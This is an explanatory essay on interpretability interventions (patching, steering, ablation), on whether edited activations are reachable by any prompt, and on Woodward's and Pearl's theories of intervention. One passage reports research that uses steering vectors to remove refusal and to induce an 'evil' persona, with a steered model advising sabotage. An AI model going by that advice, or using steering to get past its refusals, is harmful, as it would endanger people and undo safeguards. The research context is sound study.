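# Setting neural network activations to values no input could produce, and whether such interventions count as possible

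## What does it mean to set an activation to a value no input could produce?

A neural network is a mathematical function that computes its output in stages. Each stage takes a list of numbers from the previous one, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute and how, rely heavily on experiments in which they overwrite some activations partway through the computation, let the rest run, and observe the output. If the output changes, they count that as evidence that those activations matter for the behaviour under study, and often as evidence about what information the activations carry.

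Once a network's weights are fixed, its input determines every activation, so an experimenter who sets an activation by hand may put the network into a state that no input would produce. People disagree about whether an experiment in such a state is a proper causal test, and about how much it can teach anyone about the network when nobody is editing it. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) raise the general concern that researchers assume the states they create are realistic for the model, often without testing that assumption.

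### Networks as chains of functions

To state the problem exactly, it helps to cut the network in two at some layer. In the notation of Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, slightly simplified, the two halves are

h = f(x) and y = g(h).

Here x is the input, h is the list of d real numbers at the cut, and y is the output. The function f covers everything before the cut and g everything after it. Both are deterministic: the same x gives the same h. (A chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions, but that is because software picks words at random from the probabilities that the network has computed.)

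In a language model, x is a prompt, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, treat the model as a composition of simple blocks that maps each prompt, up to some maximum length, to a vector of real numbers. The inputs are therefore discrete and, given the maximum length, finite in number, while the activations lie in a continuous space.

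Nearly all current language models are transformers, and much of the editing happens in a part of the transformer that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A series of blocks follows, each with an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total that starts as the embedding, and this total is the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A final step converts the total into scores for the next token.

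Later layers take whatever vector the residual stream holds at that point and have no separate record of how it was produced, so the stream is a convenient place to intervene. The stream has one such vector per token position, so y = g(h) holds exactly only if h includes the vectors at all positions. An experimenter who changes the stream at one position therefore changes only part of h.

### How code overwrites an activation

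Deep learning libraries let a user attach a hook, a small function that runs whenever the computation reaches a chosen component. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. On the prompt "The truth is the", a hook in layer 16 sets three MLP neurons to 10 at the last token, and the model's continuation changes to "lie". The edit takes a few lines of code, which don't check whether any prompt would bring those three neurons to 10.

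A patch overwrites some or all of an activation during a run, often with values copied from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the usual procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces the output of one component, such as an MLP layer, with the saved output. The experimenter then checks whether the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats this for the other layers. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a large shift suggests that the patched component processes the landmark or facts about it. The smallest patch replaces a single neuron, so entry i of h comes from the source run (the Louvre) and every other entry keeps its value from the base run (the Colosseum).

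Steering means adding a fixed vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) defines it as adding λv at every token position, where λ sets the strength. The vector v is commonly the mean activation on one set of prompts minus the mean on a contrasting set, such as prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. Ablation is a cruder intervention that replaces an activation with zero, or with the neuron's average over some dataset, to see what stops working.

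### Reachable and unreachable states

Collect every h that the first half of the network can produce:

H = {f(x) : x in X},

where X is the set of permitted inputs. Mathematicians call H the image of f, or its range. A reachable state is a member of H, and an unreachable state is any other vector of the same length.

The second half of the network, g, was trained only on members of H, but it can take any list of d numbers as input because it is a formula of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The dispute comes from this mismatch between the states that f can produce and the much larger space that g accepts. For language models, Mishra and colleagues describe the image of f as a countable set of points in a continuous space, with "holes" everywhere else, and they argue that steering almost surely moves the activation into a hole.

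Whether a state is reachable depends on which inputs are allowed. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added units to pretrained language models and set each unit's threshold just above the highest level its input reached on any of their benchmark prompts. A positive value for such a unit is therefore unreachable with those prompts, but if any text is allowed, some string might still switch the unit on.

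Whether a state is reachable also depends on how much of the network counts as the "state". Suppose an experimenter copies the whole of h, at every position, from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run. The resulting state is reachable because the Louvre prompt produces it, but the model then just finishes the Louvre run, so the experimenter learns nothing. Patching becomes informative when it replaces part of the state and keeps the rest, which is also when it can create a state that no input could produce.

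There are two ways to leave the set of activations that inputs can produce. The simpler is to set a single activation to a value that no input gives it. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it can never output −1, and setting its output to −1 leaves the set. Zero ablation, which sets a neuron's value to 0, does the same if that value always lies between 3 and 5. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. These are examples only if no prompt can drive the feature that high.

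The other way is to combine values that each occur on some input but never occur together. Grant and colleagues give the example of a class of inputs whose activations fill a disc of radius r. Patching the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point into its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge, though both coordinates came from real runs. Such patches are certain to stay inside the region only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because only then does every value of one coordinate occur with every value of the others. Liu and Chen planted pathways in language models, one family of which combines values in a similar way. Each pathway in this family spreads its effect over 128 neurons and clips each neuron to its range on benchmark prompts, so only the combination is unnatural. The Colosseum patch probably belongs here too,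 because the new MLP output comes from a real run about the Louvre while the rest of the stream comes from a run about the Colosseum.

Whether an activation is reachable, meaning that some input produces it, is separate from how rare it is. A page of random characters might push a neuron to a level that ordinary prose never approaches. That state is reachable but off-distribution, meaning far from the states that typical inputs produce. Conversely, changing a common activation by a billionth may give a state that no input produces, even though it is extremely close to a reachable one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between prompts over ablation partly because it tends to take the model less far out of distribution, but a patched state can be close to typical states and still be unreachable. Liu and Chen describe a third standard when they say that interpretations of patching experiments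 assume a state the model "could plausibly be in". This standard would presumably exclude some reachable but strange states and allow some unreachable states that are very close to reachable ones.

### A network with two hidden units

The case of values that never occur together is the hardest to judge, and a very small network is enough to show why. It has one input x, which may be any real number, and two hidden units that both copy it, h1 = x and h2 = x. Its output is

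y = h1 + 3·ReLU(h1 − h2).

On every input the two units are equal, so the difference is 0, the ReLU term is 0, and y = x. The activation pairs that inputs can produce form the line h1 = h2, but the output formula is defined at every point in the plane.

Now run the network on x = 0 and edit the hidden units before it computes y.

| Edit in the run x = 0 | h1 | h2 | y | Does any input produce this pair? |
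|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, x = 0 |
| Set h1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | No |
| Set h2 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Set both to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes, x = 1 |

Setting h1 to 1 is an ordinary patch from the run x = 1. The values h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 each occur on some input, but the patched output is 4, while the two unpatched runs give 0 and 1. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that a patched output typically falls between the outputs of the two unpatched runs, and this one falls well outside that range. The extra 3 comes entirely from the ReLU term, which is 0 on every input. Setting both units to 1 removes it, because that pair is back on the diagonal.

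In the third row, setting h2 to 1 doesn't change the output, but h2 can still affect it, since setting h2 to −1 in the same run makes y equal 3. The second unit affects the output whenever its value falls below the first unit's, which never happens on real inputs. The pair (0, 1) is as unreachable as (1, 0), so an unsurprising output doesn't show that the network is still in a state it could have reached.

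A smaller edit doesn't avoid the problem either. With h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.999, the state is almost on the diagonal, but the ReLU term is already active and y is 1.003. From any reachable state, raising h1 by a small amount raises y by four times that amount, while lowering h1 lowers y by only the same amount, so the effect depends on which side of the diagonal the state ends up on. Steering this network by adding (1, 1) to the hidden units moves the state along the diagonal to another reachable state, while adding (1, 0) moves it off the diagonal.

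The ReLU term is an example of what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on all natural states in a given context but becomes active, and affects the output, under a patch. Their own example is a circuit with three ReLU units that sorts inputs into class A or class B, where a positive total means A. They subtract the average class-B activation from the average class-A activation and add the difference to class-B states to turn them into A. The output changes to A in both class-B cases, but in one of them only because the third unit switches on, and that unit is inactive on every natural state of either class. An experimenter who looked only at the output would see the result they hoped for. In the two-unit network, an output of 4 instead of the expected 1 would at least give them a reason to check.

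It is not yet clear whether the edit that produced that 4 was a legitimate intervention. It looks like one in the rough sense used by philosophers of causation: the code cut h1 off from x, which normally fixes it, and affected y only through h1. But the edit put the network in a state that no input could produce, and James Woodward's influential account of causation requires interventions to be in some sense possible. Even if the edit was legitimate, there is still the question of what we can learn from the 4 about a network that returns x on every input it could receive.

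## Which states can a prompt produce, and how often do edits leave them?

A language model's inputs are discrete, so its reachable states are separate points rather than an unbroken line like those of the two-unit network, which took any real number as input. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens gives a finite number of possible 20-token prompts, roughly 10^102. Even if prompts could be any length, they would still be countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. Since each prompt contributes one point, and a countable set of points in a continuous space has zero volume, a vector drawn at random from the space is unreachable with probability one.

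Computers store activations with limited precision, so the space is actually finite, but counting its points leads to much the same answer. In Llama-3.2-1B the residual stream has 2,048 numbers per position, and at 16 bits each they allow up to 2^32,768 different vectors. Each vector depends only on the tokens up to its position, so the first can take at most one value per token in the vocabulary, which is about 128,000, or 2^17. A state that covers n positions has up to 2^(32,768n) possible settings, and prompts reach at most about 2^(17n) of them.

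### Different prompts give different states

If each state belongs to a single prompt, then part of a state is enough to determine the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that in transformers that read left to right, as chatbots do, different prompts produce different vectors at the last token position with probability one, so the map from prompts to these vectors is injective. The theorem applies to models that start with random weights and train for any finite number of steps of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts the weights a little at a time.

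The proof takes two prompts s and s′ and treats the gap between their last-token vectors as a function of the weights θ:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The theorem allows only real-analytic components, meaning functions that a convergent power series describes near every point. Smooth activation functions such as GELU qualify, but ReLU doesn't, because of its corner at zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. So if even one setting of the weights gives s and s′ different vectors, nearly all settings do.

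Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting. If the prompts differ in their last token, they switch off everything except the embeddings. If the prompts differ earlier, they set one attention head to carry information from the first mismatched token to the last position. Randomly chosen weights therefore have zero probability of producing a collision. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step almost never maps a region of positive volume in weight space to a set of zero volume.

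Someone could still build a collision on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for accidental collisions in about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. The search covered a negligible share of all prompts, so the evidence against accidental collisions comes mainly from the theorem. But the theorem assumes exact real numbers. At 16 bits per number, Llama-3.2-1B has more prompts of 2,000 tokens than possible vectors at one position, so some of these prompts must share a vector.

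### Which edits stay reachable

Injectivity alone shows that no prompt can produce many patched states. The vector at each position is the last-token vector of the text up to that point, so after at least one block it almost surely identifies that text. Suppose a researcher edits a middle layer at the landmark's position in "The Colosseum is in" and leaves the final position alone. Only the Colosseum prompt produces that final vector, and that prompt produces the unedited vector at the landmark's position, so no prompt produces the edited combination. This holds whether the researcher copied in a vector from the Louvre run, zeroed one neuron or changed a single number in its tenth decimal place.

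An edit to the final position alone is slightly less constrained. The earlier positions fix every token except the last, so the edited vector is reachable only if some last token produces it. Each token in the vocabulary produces one vector at that position.

| Edit | Does some prompt produce the result? |
|---|---|
| Copy an entire layer, at all positions, from one other run of the same length | Yes, the other run's prompt |
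| Before the first block, replace one token's embedding with another token's | Yes, the prompt with that token changed |
| In a middle layer, copy the final position's vector from a prompt that differs only in its last token | Yes, the other prompt |
| In a middle layer, copy the final position's vector from a prompt that differs earlier | Almost surely not |
| In a middle layer, change anything at an earlier position and leave the final position alone | Almost surely not |

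Even the whole-layer swap keeps the state reachable for only one pass through the network. If the model then generates more text, each new position also reads the original run's stored values from the layers below the edit. The state becomes a mixture again unless the researcher replaces those values too.

### Steering vectors

Steering changes the vector at every position, so no untouched vector remains to identify the original prompt. Some quite different prompt might, in principle, produce the whole steered sequence. Mishra and colleagues set out to rule this out. They write the steered state at each position as

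F(steered states at earlier positions, current token) + λv,

where F is the model's ordinary computation, and they ask whether it can equal a natural state of any other prompt. In mathematical terms they ask about surjectivity: a map is surjective if every point of the target space comes from some input.

In their simplest theorem, Mishra and colleagues draw both the weights and v at random. At the first position, the steered vector is one token's natural vector plus λv, so it matches another token's natural vector only if λv equals the difference between the two natural vectors. There are finitely many such differences, so the probability that a random λv equals one of them is zero. For later positions, they reuse the argument about real-analytic functions, replacing D with the gap between the steered state and a natural state.

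Researchers usually compute a steering vector as a difference of means rather than drawing it at random. This difference depends on the same weights as the states it shifts, so adding it could conceivably turn one reachable state into another. If each of the two contrasting sets contains a single prompt, v is the difference between two reachable vectors, and adding it to one of them gives the other. Mishra and colleagues therefore assume that each set has at least two prompts. They also assume that the prompts are not all the same length, and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set.

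Under these assumptions, v is still a real-analytic function of the weights, so the proof again needs only one setting of the weights at which the steered and natural states differ. It constructs one for each way two prompts can differ. The assumption about shared tokens looks too strong for chat models, since chat software usually opens every prompt with the same marker. This is a gap in the proof as written, but it gives little reason to expect steered states to match natural ones.

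An adversary could make the steered state at one position match a state that another prompt produces, by setting the steering vector v to the difference between the two prompts' states there. Mishra and colleagues prove that the next position then almost surely fails to match, because steering adds the same vector at every position. The adversary could match every position by using a different vector for each, but that amounts to copying the entire layer from another run.

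Each of these theorems shows that, for a fixed pair of prompts, the probability of a match is zero. There are only countably many pairs, and countably many zeros add up to zero, so almost surely no prompt produces the steered state. The probability is over the random draw of the weights before training (and of v in the simplest theorem), so the theorems can't guarantee this for any particular model.

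### Trying to turn steered activations back into prompts

Mishra and colleagues tested particular models with SIPIT, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from one layer's vectors. It tries tokens at the first position until one produces the observed vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

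Mishra and colleagues applied SIPIT to three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used two steering vectors, with 10 prompts for each. One vector removes the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the other gives the model an "evil" persona.

SIPIT recovered the prompts from natural activations in all three models, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. Mishra and colleagues then accepted the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match. This recovered the original prompt exactly in most cases and came close in the rest. For example, when asked how to get ahead in a career quickly, Llama steered with the persona vector recommended sabotaging people who stand in the way. The reconstructed prompt was the same question, word for word, but without steering Llama answered it with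 the usual advice about goals and networks.

It may seem odd that the steered state matches no prompt and yet lies nearest to the prompt it came from, but simple geometry allows both. At the first position, let h be the natural vector of the true token and c that of some other token. The steered vector h + λv is closer to c than to h only if

2λ v·(c − h) > ‖c − h‖².

If v is nearly perpendicular to the differences between tokens, adding λv can move the state far from h without bringing it closer to c. Mishra and colleagues also raised λ and found that the steered state still projected back close to the original prompt, as one would expect with such a v.

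SIPIT searches only for prompts of the same length as the original, so it can't find a longer prompt that reproduces the steered states at later positions, after an added prefix. But if the search fails at the first position, no prompt of any length can reproduce the steered run from its beginning, because the search there covers the whole vocabulary and that position's vector doesn't depend on anything that follows. To look for prefixes, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 worked examples of compliance before the request, which moved the activations further from the steered ones. This is little evidence about other prefixes, which are far too numerous to search.

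### How little exact unreachability shows

The theorems hold however small v is. A random vector with a length of one trillionth makes the state unreachable just as surely as one that turns the output into gibberish. A researcher therefore can't use exact unreachability to judge how much an edit has disturbed the network.

Ordinary use of a model can also fail this standard if it is applied strictly. Mishra and colleagues note that a language model's activations vary slightly when the software processes several inputs in one batch. Running an unedited model in a different batch can therefore produce a state that the prompt "never" produces. Because of this variation, their main test counted a match when the best token's distance was about ten times smaller than the next best token's, rather than requiring an exact match. They also confirmed distances of exactly zero on single inputs. With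 this tolerance, the experiment shows more than the theorems do, because the steered states differed from every candidate by much more than rounding error.

The proof doesn't cover quantization, the rounding of weights to a few bits to save memory, because rounding isn't real-analytic. Mishra and colleagues repeated the test on a version of Llama with 4-bit weights and got the same result. They leave open whether some prompt comes close to a steered state without matching it. Closeness would matter more in practice than an exact match. The rest of the network is continuous, so a small enough difference in the activation changes the output scores only slightly.

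Mishra and colleagues' proof covers only internal states, and different states can lead to the same text. It therefore doesn't establish the stronger claim they sometimes make, that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour. In one of their own experiments, they showed Llama-3.2-1B a steered response and asked for a copy. The model reproduced it verbatim, but its activations at those positions still differed from the steered ones.

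### With continuous inputs, every residual-stream state is reachable

Another theorem appears to contradict all of this. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that transformers of the GPT type are surjective. Their argument uses the fact that each layer in such a transformer normalises its input, rescaling it to a standard size, before computing what it adds to the residual stream:

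g(x) = x + f(LN(x)),

where LN is the normalisation and f is the attention layer or MLP. To reach a target y, one needs an x such that x = y − f(LN(x)). Normalised vectors all lie within a fixed distance of the origin, so f can only add a vector of limited length, at most M. The map from x to y − f(LN(x)) therefore sends the ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the x required. The same argument works for all token positions together, and since each layer reaches every target, a stack of layers does too.

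A researcher who could feed the model any vectors in place of token embeddings could therefore reach every state of the residual stream, including steered states. As a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab got GPT-2's last layer to decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training.

The two results concern the same function but allow different inputs. Doubling a number gives every real number if the input may be any real number, but only the even integers if the input must be an integer. Jiang and Haghtalab assume direct control over the embeddings and note that their theorems don't apply directly to prompts, which can supply only embeddings from the model's fixed table.

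Injectivity also depends on which inputs count. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes invertibility over all vectors from invertibility over actual token sequences. Transformers have only the second, because normalisation and other steps can map different vectors to the same output. The residual stream can reach every state if the inputs are arbitrary vectors, but several inputs may lead to the same one. Each prompt almost surely produces its own state, and no prompt reaches nearly all of the space.

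The guarantee for continuous inputs requires control of the embedding at every position. Mishra and colleagues optimised up to 15 free vectors in front of an ordinary prompt and failed to reproduce the steered responses. This is consistent with the theorem, because the prompt's own embeddings stayed fixed. Jiang and Haghtalab also show that the guarantee fails for an attention layer or a two-layer MLP without the step that adds its input back. For example, if an MLP uses ReLU and all the weights into one output coordinate are positive, that coordinate can never fall below its bias. So a patch to a component's own output may be impossible to produce even with free choice of embeddings.

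Generation also restricts which states are reachable. If the model's output vector becomes its next input, the second output must stay within a bounded distance of the first, because the layers add only a limited amount. Consecutive outputs farther apart than that are unreachable even with continuous inputs.

Depending on which inputs are permitted, they can thus reach either every state in the residual stream or only scattered points with zero volume. An edited state's distance from the states that typical prompts produce is a more useful measure, because neither answer separates mild edits from drastic ones. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that reaching some states may take very large or highly atypical inputs.

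### How far patches move from natural states

Grant and colleagues model the natural states of a class of inputs as a filled region. This is an idealisation, given that prompts reach only separate points, but it suits a question about distance. Their disc example has a short proof. Let the source state be offset from the centre by u = (u₁, u₂) and the target by w = (w₁, w₂), with both offsets no longer than the radius r. A patch that takes the first coordinate from the source and keeps the second from the target has offset (u₁, w₂), and it lies outside the disc whenever

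u₁² + w₂² > r².

The largest distance such a patch can produce is r√2, as in the earlier example, where u = (r, 0) and w = (0, r).

Most patches don't go that far. If both states are uniformly random points in the disc, the chance of leaving it is 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9%. In a ball with thousands of dimensions, with half the coordinates taken from each state, the chance rises to nearly one half, but the typical overshoot shrinks to a small fraction of the radius.

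Correlation between neurons makes patches much more disruptive. If two neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, their values are nearly the same within a single run. Patching one of them with its value from an unrelated run makes the typical difference between them ten times as large. The two-unit network was the extreme case, with a correlation of exactly 1.

Grant and colleagues also prove that if every possible coordinate patch between members of a set stays in the set, then the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. Any such combination can be built by starting from a member with the right first coordinate and patching in each remaining coordinate from a member that has the right value there. Each step stays inside the set, so the final combination belongs to it. A convex region (one with no dents or holes) that meets this patching condition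 must therefore be a box of the kind described earlier.

The result also applies to separate points. Suppose each of two neurons takes a different value on every one of 1,000 prompts. Patching can produce a million pairs of values, but the original prompts produce only 1,000 of them.

To find out whether edits diverge in practice, Grant and colleagues compared natural and edited activations for three methods:

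- **Mean-difference patching** adds a difference of means, as steering usually does. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer.
- **Sparse autoencoder reconstruction** replaces an activation with an approximation built from a small number of learned features. They used 2,000 vectors from layer 25 of the same model.
- **Boundless DAS** (distributed alignment search) learns a new set of coordinates intended to match the variables of a hypothesised algorithm, and then swaps some of those coordinates between runs. They used 1,000 vectors from a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

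Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For each method, they compared the distance between edited and natural activations with a baseline distance between two sets of natural activations. The distance for edited activations exceeded the baseline for all three methods.

The reconstruction result is the most informative because a sparse autoencoder is supposed to return the activation it received, so all of the distance is error. Patches and steering vectors are meant to move the activation, so some of their distance may be intended. Boundless DAS shows that choosing better coordinates doesn't remove the problem by itself. Swapping learned coordinates is still coordinate patching, so the result stays inside the natural region only if that region contains every combination of the swapped and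 unswapped parts.

These measurements show that the clouds differ, but not what share of individual edits fall outside the natural region. The earth mover's distance would also rise if the edited states were bunched too tightly inside that region. Grant and colleagues therefore added other measures, including the distance from each edited state to its nearest natural sample and to a flat approximation of the natural states around it. These also separated edited from natural activations.

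These comparisons all use a few hundred or a few thousand natural samples, so a state that looks far from the samples might be close to one that some unusual text produces. Grant and colleagues also caution that divergence doesn't by itself make a method's conclusions wrong, since the part of the activation that changed may not affect later layers.

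## What does Woodward mean by a possible intervention?

Whether an edit was a proper causal test depends on what counts as intervening on a cause, so how far the edited state lies from natural ones doesn't settle it. Philosophers have discussed what counts as an intervention mainly with examples from medicine, the weather and physics.

James Woodward starts from the idea that changing a cause in the right way changes its effect. In his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), X causes Y if at least one possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of Y's values. Van der Galiën, in *Making Things Happen: A Critical Philosophical Reflection*, gives the example of a rotary switch that turns a lamp on once it passes 90 degrees. Turning the switch from 30 to 60 degrees leaves the lamp off, but turning it from 30 to 120 degrees lights the lamp, so the position of the switch is a cause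 of the lamp being on.

Woodward defines "intervention" precisely. What he means by "possible" is harder to pin down, and his wording has changed over the years.

### Four conditions on an intervention

Some ways of changing X don't fairly test whether X causes Y. When atmospheric pressure drops, barometer readings fall and storms follow. Suppose an experimenter sets a barometer's needle by hand, but checks the true pressure first and sets the needle to match. Low readings will still precede storms, even though the readings don't cause the storms. Similarly, patients given a drug that has no effect of its own may recover because receiving treatment raises their hopes, so recovery follows the drug even though the drug didn't cause it.

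In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward excludes such cases with four conditions. If I is whatever changes X, then I is an intervention on X with respect to Y only if:

- M1: I is the only cause of X, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- M2: I doesn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- M3: nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
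- M4: I leaves all other causes of Y at their existing values, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

The experimenter with the barometer breaks M3, because the pressure influences both how the experimenter sets the needle and whether a storm comes. The doctor breaks M2, because the treatment affects recovery through the patients' hopes. An event with no human involvement can meet all four conditions.

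The conditions use causal language, so Woodward doesn't claim that they reduce causation to something simpler. He argues that they are still informative because one can check them without already knowing whether X causes Y.

Strandin (2020) explains in *Taking Control* that Woodward no longer requires an intervention to cut X off from its usual causes. Woodward also accepts "soft" interventions, which add an independent influence on X and leave its usual causes in place. For example, giving people random amounts of money on top of their existing income is a soft intervention on income.

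### Direct causes and combinations that never occur naturally

Woodward calls X a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if a possible intervention on X would change Y while separate interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed at some value. A case that van der Galiën discusses shows why the other variables have to stay fixed:

Y = X + Z and Z = −X.

Suppose X affects Y both directly and through Z, and the two effects cancel, so intervening on X alone always leaves Y at 0. Now suppose X = 1 and Z = −1. If one intervention holds Z at −1 while another raises X to 2, Y rises from 0 to 1. X is therefore a direct cause of Y.

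In the undisturbed system, Z always equals −X, so X is never 2 while Z is −1. Woodward's test for direct causation can therefore require combinations of values that the system doesn't produce by itself.

Woodward concedes that such combinations may seem artificial but points out that biologists use them. Suppose one group of genes produces a trait, and a backup group switches on only when the first is off. Turning off the first group alone leaves the trait in place because the backup takes over. The two groups are never both off in an unaltered organism, but a geneticist can hold the backup off and then turn off the first group to see whether the trait disappears.

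### Pearl's setting intervention

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes interventions differently. His causal models have one equation for each variable,

Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ),

where Paᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes in the model and Uᵢ for everything the model leaves out. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, and Pearl assumes that one can disrupt any mechanism without disturbing the others. To intervene on Xᵢ, he deletes its equation, writes Xᵢ = xᵢ in its place, and leaves every other equation as it was. He writes the result as do(Xᵢ = xᵢ).

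Setting a variable to a value differs from observing that it has that value. A low barometer reading is evidence of a coming storm, so P(storm | low reading) is greater than P(storm). But P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm), because under the new equation the reading no longer depends on the air pressure.

Pearl's procedure doesn't specify what could cause the new value, or whether anything could. Woodward calls this a setting intervention. In his own conditions, the intervention I is a further cause, so we can ask whether such a cause could exist. He calls an intervention possibility-constrained if it counts only when it is possible in some stated sense. On that approach, "X causes Y" is true only if some possible intervention on X would change Y.

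### The moon and the tides

Woodward doesn't require that humans be able to carry out a possible intervention, since there were causes long before there were humans. He also doesn't require that the laws of physics allow it. His main example for the second point is the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides.

A direct test of this claim would have to change the moon's pull on the oceans without affecting the tides in any other way. One could move the moon by bringing another massive body near it, but that body's gravity would also pull on the oceans, which violates M2. Perhaps every physically possible way of moving the moon has some such side effect. In that case, if possible interventions had to be physically possible, the moon might not count as a cause of the tides.

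But we can use Newtonian theory to work out what a clean intervention would do. The pulls of separate bodies add up, so we can calculate the moon's effect at a new distance and leave out the pull of whatever moved it there. The moon's tidal force falls with the cube of its distance, so at twice the distance it would be one eighth as strong. For Woodward, such a calculation is enough to support the causal claim.

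His other example is a truly random event. Nothing can cause such an event, so no intervention can bring it about, yet it can still have effects. Strandin adds a real example, a random number generator that detects alpha particles from americium-241. As far as physicists know, nothing can make the source emit a particle at a chosen moment, but the emissions surely cause the numbers on the screen.

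### From logical possibility to an empirically grounded theory

In *Making Things Happen*, Woodward says that physical impossibility doesn't matter if there is "some basis for assessing the truth of counterfactual claims" about the intervention. According to Strandin, this basis includes at least a coherent conception of what it would be to change the variable and some grounds for saying what would follow from changing only that variable. Woodward then concludes that an intervention is possible if it is "logically or conceptually possible" for a process that meets his conditions to occur.

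The two formulations aren't equivalent. A process may involve no contradiction even though nobody has grounds for saying what it would lead to. The second formulation, taken alone, would allow such a process, but the first would not.

In his later wording, Woodward gives more weight to having a basis for saying what would happen under an intervention. In an earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he asks for a "principled basis" for such claims. In the current version, the intervention must have a coherent description within an empirically grounded theoretical or mathematical framework, and the framework must determine what would happen if the intervention took place. This is stricter than logical possibility, but the requirement isn't new, since Woodward already asked for some basis in the book.

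The current standard still allows physically impossible interventions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward mentions the Dirac delta function, which can describe a push that delivers all its force in a single instant. Presumably no real push does this, but the mathematics is consistent, and physicists routinely use it to work out how a system would respond.

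It is less clear whether a possible intervention is an event that could happen or a calculation that someone could do. Pearl treats his own interventions as calculations. When the philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that one can't always disrupt a real mechanism separately from the others, he replied that one can always change one equation and keep the rest, whatever is true of the physical parts. Woodward's treatment of the moon looks similar, because he supports the causal claim with a calculation. Yet he still speaks of a process that occurs, and Strandin finds it unclear how the process and the calculation are connected. Woodward's later wording at least shows that he also requires the calculation to describe something coherent and the theory behind it to be supported by evidence.

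### Cases that the standard excludes or leaves in doubt

On Woodward's account, testing whether being a raven causes a bird to be black would require changing whether something is a raven. He imagines a variable "animal" with the values lizard, kitten and raven, and argues that we have no coherent idea of changing one into another. Changing a variable seems to require that the same thing could have either value, as the same particle can be in one place or another. It is hard to see how a raven could become a lizard and remain the same animal.

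On a pure setting view this isn't an obstacle. Let X be 0 for a kitten and 1 for a lizard, let Y be 0 for a warm-blooded animal and 1 for a cold-blooded one, and write Y = X. Setting X to 0 instead of 1 changes Y, so on this view being a kitten causes warm-bloodedness.

Some philosophers find such claims obviously true, which gives them a reason to prefer the setting view. Others would replace the claim about ravens with one about the genes and biochemical pathways that produce black feathers. Researchers can manipulate these, so it is clear how to test the new claim.

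The claim that the universe's entire state at one time causes its entire state at a later time raises a different difficulty. An intervention on the earlier state would need something outside that state to carry it out, and by stipulation there is nothing outside it. On a pure setting view, the earlier state still counts as a cause, because we can imagine a different earlier state and use the laws of nature to calculate the later one.

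Surprisingly, Pearl doesn't take the setting view here. He writes that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that his claim assumes something must be able to carry out the intervention, which replacing an equation doesn't require. Woodward has some sympathy with Pearl's remark but treats the question as unresolved.

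In general relativity, the stress-energy tensor, which describes matter and energy, and the metric, which describes the geometry of spacetime, are an example of two variables that are too closely connected. The field equations relate them, and with suitable initial and boundary conditions, one can choose a stress-energy tensor and calculate the metric that goes with it. On a setting view, the stress-energy tensor therefore causes the metric.

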